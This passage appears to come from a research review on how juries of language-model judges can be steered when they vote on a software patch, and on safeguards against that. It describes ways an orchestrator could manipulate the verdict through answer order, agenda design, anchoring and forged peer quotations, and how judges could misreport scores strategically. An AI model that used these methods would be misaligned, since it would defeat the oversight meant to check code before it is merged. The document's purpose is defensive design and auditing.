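Other studies have measured how much judges' errors overlap in general. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges also tended to err in the same direction. They wrongly reported a contradiction in 51% of these shared errors, although only 16.5% of the items contained one. Even a unanimous vote of the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* was worth only about 3.5 independent votes. Errors overlap far more among copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made only of Qwen3 models, so five such votes are worth little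 more than one.

These figures cover errors of every kind, and there is less evidence on how far specific biases overlap. For the order of scores, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B leaned in opposite directions, so a panel with both might cancel some of the bias. For the position of answers, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, GPT-4o-mini moderately favoured it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral. A panel of these three would contain two judges with the same bias. For wording, the fall in agreement that Elkins and Chun observed shows that negation affects models differently, so a panel might help somewhat.

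How much a panel helps against position bias depends on how often its members flip (change their verdict when the order is swapped) on the same pairs and in the same direction. Most published results give a flip rate for each judge separately, which isn't enough to calculate this overlap. Two judges that each flip on 10% of pairs might flip on all the same pairs or on none in common.

### Changing a verdict and choosing it

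A high flip rate does not always let an orchestrator choose the result in advance. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs, but the first answer's share of wins was only about 1 percentage point away from 50%, so its flips seem to have gone in both directions. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of pairs, and the first answer's share was 19 points away from 50%. An orchestrator that can ask only once could exploit Qwen's bias by putting the answer it wants to win in the position Qwen favours, but it would gain almost nothing from trying this with GPT-5.4-mini.

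Even a strong bias may not carry over from one task to another. In *BayesJudge*, order influenced GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 comparisons of summaries, and the model favoured the second answer in 273 of them. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The two studies in *JEV versus LLMs* had nearly the same flip rate, yet the model leaned towards the second statement in one and hardly leaned either way in the other. An orchestrator would therefore need a trial run on the same task to learn which position helps the answer it prefers.

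An orchestrator that can query a judge as often as it likes doesn't need to know which position the judge favors. It can try both orders and report the result it prefers. If swapping two answers reverses the winner, each answer wins in one order, and the orchestrator can choose between them. The flip rate is therefore roughly the share of pairs on which it can choose the result. In Norman and colleagues' test, this rate was 2% to 4% for the best judges and more than a third for the weakest judges on hard pairs.

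The most direct evidence for deliberate steering comes from anchoring. In both anchoring experiments, the researchers chose a label or a range of scores beforehand, and the judges moved towards it. Hu and Qu anchored a whole panel, but could reliably push it only towards "unsafe". When the colleagues called harmful items safe, the panel missed 7.7% of them, compared with 6.3% when the colleagues abstained. In their main experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges only low scores, which demonstrates how to get a text rejected but not accepted. There is therefore better evidence that an orchestrator can get a patch blocked than that it can get one approved.

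The small models that Elkins and Chun tested tended to disagree with proposals, so anyone who knew this could steer them through wording. The direction of the results for number comparisons was also predictable. The neutral rewordings in *JudgeSense* show only that answers change. Several models had a stable bias related to the order of scores and criteria, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether someone could use it to make a chosen candidate win.

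All these experiments used changes that the researchers had fixed in advance. An orchestrator could combine several such changes and give each member a different prompt. Suppose three judges compare two patches and vote two to one against the orchestrator's favourite. Each of the two opposing judges has an independent 10% chance of changing sides when the orchestrator swaps the order of the patches in that judge's prompt. The orchestrator needs only one of them to switch, so it can reverse the verdict with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%, nearly twice the rate for a single judge.

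## Safeguards and what each one costs

The impossibility theorems rule out a perfect aggregation rule, but a designer can still block some ways of steering the verdict on the patch and make others visible. The table lists the main safeguards. "Tested" means that researchers have measured the safeguard on language models, "proved" means that a theorem supports it, and "argued" means that only reasoning supports it.

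| Problem | Safeguard | Main price | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient questions or premises | Publish the agenda and the rule in advance | No room for unforeseen faults | Argued |
| | Ask about premises and conclusion, and flag conflicts | More calls, and some cases go to a human | Argued |
| Contradictory answers | Demand more than a simple majority | Open questions | Proved |
| Convenient order | Draw the order at random, or report every order | A lottery, or no single verdict | Argued |
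| Biased judges | Show both positions | Twice the calls, more ties | Tested |
| | Rotate the order of the scores | Ten calls per item in one test | Tested |
| | Use separate contexts and several wordings | More calls | Argued |
| Misreporting | Seal the answers | No discussion | Tested for accuracy only |
| | Take the median of scores | Linked scores can conflict | Proved; robust averages tested against corrupted scores |
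| | Vote on the conclusion alone | No agreed reasons | Proved |
| False quotations of other judges | Check quotations against independent votes | Extra answers, and a reliable majority | Tested in simulation |

### Fixing the questions in advance

An orchestrator can't choose convenient questions if it has to publish the agenda, the wording, the premises and the aggregation rule before any model receives the patch. It could still try several agendas in private beforehand, so the system should also log every call to a model.

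Someone other than the orchestrator should write the agenda, such as the team responsible for the acceptance policy. That team gains some power, since it can make the committee more lenient by dividing the premises finely, but it can't tailor the questions to answers it hasn't seen. The drawback is that a fixed agenda can leave out relevant problems. If A thinks the patch is too slow and the agenda covers only functional and security faults, A can't raise the problem in the vote. The orchestrator could let members report such problems to a human, separately from the vote.

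The program should also collect answers on *p* (no functional fault), *q* (no security fault) and *c* (free of faults), even if the rule uses only some of them. When the majority accepts *p* and *q* but rejects *c*, it flags the conflict and sends the patch to a human.

We can estimate how often this would happen from the model of Bovens and Rabinowicz, in which members make independent mistakes. If three members are each right about a premise 80% of the time, and each premise is true half the time, the program would flag 3.8% of patches, and about 64% of those would be sound. If the members are right 60% of the time, it would flag 8.6%, and only 36% of those would be sound. Reviewing the flagged patches would therefore take little human time, but the reviewer couldn't decide whether to accept a patch from the flag alone.

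It also misses any mistake that the members share, because they agree on it. It can only find conflicts between answers to questions that somebody asked, so it has nothing to flag if the orchestrator asks only about *p* and *q*.

### Demanding more than a majority

Dietrich and List show that a committee can use a quota rule to avoid contradictions without treating any answer as a premise. The committee accepts a proposition only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, where *k* is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda.

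For the patch, *k* is 3, so the required share is more than two thirds. In Endriss's example of a 30-member committee, a threshold of 21 guarantees consistency, but 20 does not.

To see why a threshold of 21 is enough, suppose *p*, *q* and not-*c* each had at least 21 supporters. That would make at least 63 acceptances, or more than two per member, so at least one member would have accepted all three and been inconsistent. A threshold of 20 is too low because if ten members answer like A, ten like B and ten like C, each of the three propositions has 20 supporters and the committee accepts a contradiction.

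This safeguard leaves many questions open. In the committee of 30, a proposition with 10 to 20 supporters is neither accepted nor rejected. The threshold also rises with *k*. If a verdict depends on ten separate checks, *k* is 11, and any committee of up to 11 members has to be unanimous.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee accuracy. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* all agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Requiring unanimity would have left about two thirds of the items undecided and still given the wrong verdict on about one in eleven of the rest.

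The thresholds don't have to be equal. Under Dietrich and List's general condition, the thresholds for every minimal inconsistent set must add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of members and *k* is now the size of that set. For three members and the set of *p*, *q* and not-*c*, the sum must be at least 7, so two of the propositions can pass with two votes each if the remaining one needs all three votes.

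| Needs all three votes | The committee accepts | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | *q* and not-*c* | a functional fault (C's view) |
| *q* | *p* and not-*c* | a security fault (B's view) |
| not-*c* | *p* and *q* | no fault (A's view) |

In each row, the committee officially leaves one question open, but anyone can work out that answer from the other two. Whoever decides which proposition needs unanimity can therefore choose among the same three results as someone who controls the order of the questions. Equal thresholds remove this choice, but with A, B and C they also leave all three questions unanswered.

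An auditor can check a set of thresholds quickly. Dietrich and List point out that the number of conditions depends only on the agenda, so it doesn't grow with the size of the committee.

### Taking away the choice of order

If the committee settles its questions one at a time, the orchestrator can draw the order at random. With *p*, *q* and *c*, the patch then has a one-in-three chance of acceptance. Nobody can pick the result, but it depends on chance, and a developer who can resubmit the same patch twice has about a 70% chance of getting it accepted at least once. The system should therefore make only one draw per patch, using a source of randomness that the orchestrator doesn't control.

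A more informative option is to compute the verdict under every order and report how the verdicts split. This needs no extra calls if the members have already answered every question separately. For long agendas, the program can instead list the verdicts that at least one order produces, which is usually much less work than going through all the orders.

The split shows whether the order of the questions mattered. It isn't the probability that the patch is sound, because adding the two questions about location halves the share of orders that accept the patch, even though no one's opinion changes.

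### Correcting for biased judges

When a judge compares two answers, the usual remedy for position bias is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this on five judges, all now older models. The comparisons came from MT-Bench and from LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficially attractive features. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the reference label.

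| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Showing the answers in both orders helped a little on ordinary comparisons but hurt on the adversarial ones, because ties replaced some correct verdicts. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which counts a tie as wrong whenever one answer is better. Ties are useful to a committee worried about steering because they show where the order would have decided the winner, but resolving them takes extra work.

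Ties can be frequent. Claude Sonnet 4 produced them on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik also told it to reason step by step and score each answer against a list of criteria, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement rose to 69.5%. But the same combination lowered Llama's score on LLMBar to 53.5%, so a designer has to test it on the judge and task they will use. The number of ties also differs between judges. In *BayesJudge*, order influenced 908 verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 142 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

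An alternative is to estimate each judge's position bias and correct for it. *DIAL* (2026) does this using some human labels, between 60 and 300 in one set of tests. *DIAL* also reports adding artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, whatever it contained. Its results stayed stable, while methods that ignored the order of the answers got worse.

Swapping the answers' positions does not correct a judge's preference for formatted answers. Four of Soumik's five judges chose an answer with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of pairs. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging.

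Xu and colleagues tested judges that give scores, comparing ten judgments made with the list of scores in rotating order to ten made in the usual order. Rotation removes position bias by design, but it clearly improved agreement with humans in only 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. It never made agreement clearly worse. A panel whose judges have little bias would pay for ten calls with almost no benefit.

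Separate contexts and varied wording have less direct support. Asking each model about *p*, *q* and *c* in separate conversations can expose contradictions that it would otherwise avoid by making its answers consistent, but with three models this takes nine calls instead of three.

Asking the same question in several wordings shows whether a verdict depends on the phrasing. But an orchestrator shouldn't count the reworded answers as extra votes, because they come from the same model.

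### Sealed answers, medians and plain verdicts

A member is less able to gain by lying if it doesn't know what the others will say, so the orchestrator can collect all answers before revealing any. This doesn't stop a member that cares only about blocking the patch, but it does keep honest members from simply following their colleagues.

Independent voting gives up discussion, which may be a small loss for the models tested so far. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three independent voters was right 89.61% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 89.55%. Every panel that debated scored 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points below its strongest member.

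*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers an explanation, using a model in which the result of a discussion depends on how accurate the agents are alone and how often they keep a disagreement to themselves. Agents withhold disagreement less when told to be honest and more when told to value cohesion. A committee that wants discussion anyway could hold a sealed vote first, then discuss and vote again, and publish both results so that readers can see whose mind the discussion changed.

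When judges give scores, taking the median stops any single judge from gaining by exaggerating. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses the median of five judges' scores to guard against unreliable judges.

Two unreliable judges out of five can't push the median outside the range of the reliable scores, but they can move it within that range. If the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the other two both give 1, the median of all five is 0.5, whereas the median of the reliable three is 0.2. The paper's claim that these two medians are equal when at most two judges are unreliable is therefore too strong.

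*RoPoLL* tested a related method, the geometric median, on panels of three open-weight judges. The method treats each judge's scores on all criteria as a point in space and picks the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. When the researchers replaced 30% of one panel's score lists with random extremes, the panel's typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. With no false scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and usually less than 1% higher.

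That is a small drawback for protection against broken judges, but the geometric median doesn't protect against strategic ones. Dietrich and List prove that a non-manipulable rule must treat each score separately, which the geometric median doesn't do. A judge could change the panel's security score by misreporting its own function score. Taking the ordinary median of each score separately avoids this, but linked scores can then contradict each other.

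If nobody needs the committee to agree on reasons, it can vote on the conclusion alone. B then gains nothing by misreporting *p*, and the patch fails by two votes to one. The developer still needs to know what to repair, so the orchestrator can attach B's and C's findings as individual opinions. But the committee hasn't endorsed either finding, and the developer may spend time on a fault that doesn't exist.

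### Checking what judges hear about each other

Judges tend to follow opinions attributed to their colleagues, so a false quotation can change a verdict. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) proposes a defence called panel-consensus verification and tests it on seven models that compare answers to questions about images.

1. Each judge answers a factual question about the image on its own, without seeing the two candidate answers or any other judge's opinion.
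2. Before a judge sees a quoted opinion, the program compares the quotation with the majority of the other judges' independent answers.
3. If they conflict, the program discards the quotation, and the judge keeps the verdict it reached without it.

On the larger of the two datasets, the program blocked 84.9% of the false quotations. It reduced the drop in the judges' accuracy caused by false quotations from 20.3 percentage points to 0.50. It also rejected 4.9% of the correct quotations from other judges.

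The method requires one extra independent answer per judge and depends on a trustworthy majority. If most judges share a blind spot, the program will discard a correct quotation and accept a wrong one. It would also tend to suppress the only judge to detect something, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. Shu tested the method only in simulation and did not test panels of other sizes.

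A simpler defence is to show judges no quotations. Genuine quotations raised accuracy by 0.42 points without verification and 1.91 points with it, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. A panel that can do without discussion therefore probably loses little by hiding its judges' answers from one another. Verification is more useful where the judges have to consult one another.

### Auditing the patch

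Most of the levers apply after the members have answered, so an auditor with the complete answers can recompute the verdict under many rules without calling a model again. For the patch, this takes fifteen answers, one from each of the three models on each of *p*, *q*, *c*, *r* (no fault in the changed files) and *s* (no fault in the dependent files).

| Method | Verdict on the patch | Fault reported |
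|---|---|---|
| Vote on *c* alone | rejected, 2–1 | not stated |
| Premises *p* and *q* | accepted | none |
| Premises *r* and *s* | rejected | changed files, kind not stated |
| Premises *p* and *r* | rejected | security fault in the changed files |
| Premises *q* and *r* | rejected | functional fault in the changed files |
| Premises *p* and *s*, or *q* and *s* | undecided | not stated |
| Kemeny rule on *p*, *q*, *c* | tie: one result accepts, two reject | none, security or functional |
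| Kemeny rule on all five questions | rejected | security or functional fault in the changed files (tie) |
| All 6 orders of *p*, *q*, *c* | accepted in 2, rejected in 4 | security in 2, functional in 2 |
| All 120 orders of the five questions | accepted in 20, rejected in 100 | security in 50, functional in 50 |
| Unanimity on every question | undecided | not stated |

The auditor can also try all fifteen sets of one or more premises from *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. Two sets lead to accepting the patch, six lead to rejecting it, five leave the verdict open and two produce contradictory premises. Both sets that lead to accepting the patch include *p* and *q* and leave out *r*.

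From this, a reader would learn that acceptance depends on sorting faults by kind and ignoring where they are. If the orchestrator reported only the premise-based result for *p* and *q*, the reader could ask why it chose those premises. The reader would also learn that the methods differ on the kind of fault but place it in the changed files whenever they locate one, which no single rule shows. A human reviewer should start with those files, looking for the security fault that B reports and the functional fault that C reports.

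The audit can also test how much the verdict depends on each member. Each member can submit three judgment sets on *p*, *q* and *c* other than its own, which gives nine possible changes by a single member. Under the premise-based rule, seven of the nine turn acceptance into rejection. In a vote on *c* alone, only two change the result, and in both, B or C approves a patch it considers faulty. The premise-based acceptance is therefore more fragile, whether a member changes its report strategically or answers differently when asked again.

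An audit like this can't show who is lying or whether the patch is sound, and it covers only the questions on the list. Without *r* and *s*, it would have missed the disagreement about location. It also needs the individual answers, which a single combined score hides. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 have the same median as three scores of 1. *DLawBench* keeps each judge's output for this reason, and *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating models, shows each judge's score and reasoning along with the spread of the scores.

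Publishing the results under every rule gives people another way to steer, since they can quote whichever result they like. The committee therefore still has to name its binding rule before it sees the answers. It should also decide in advance what happens when other rules give a different verdict. For example, it could require a human to check the alleged faults before anybody merges the patch.
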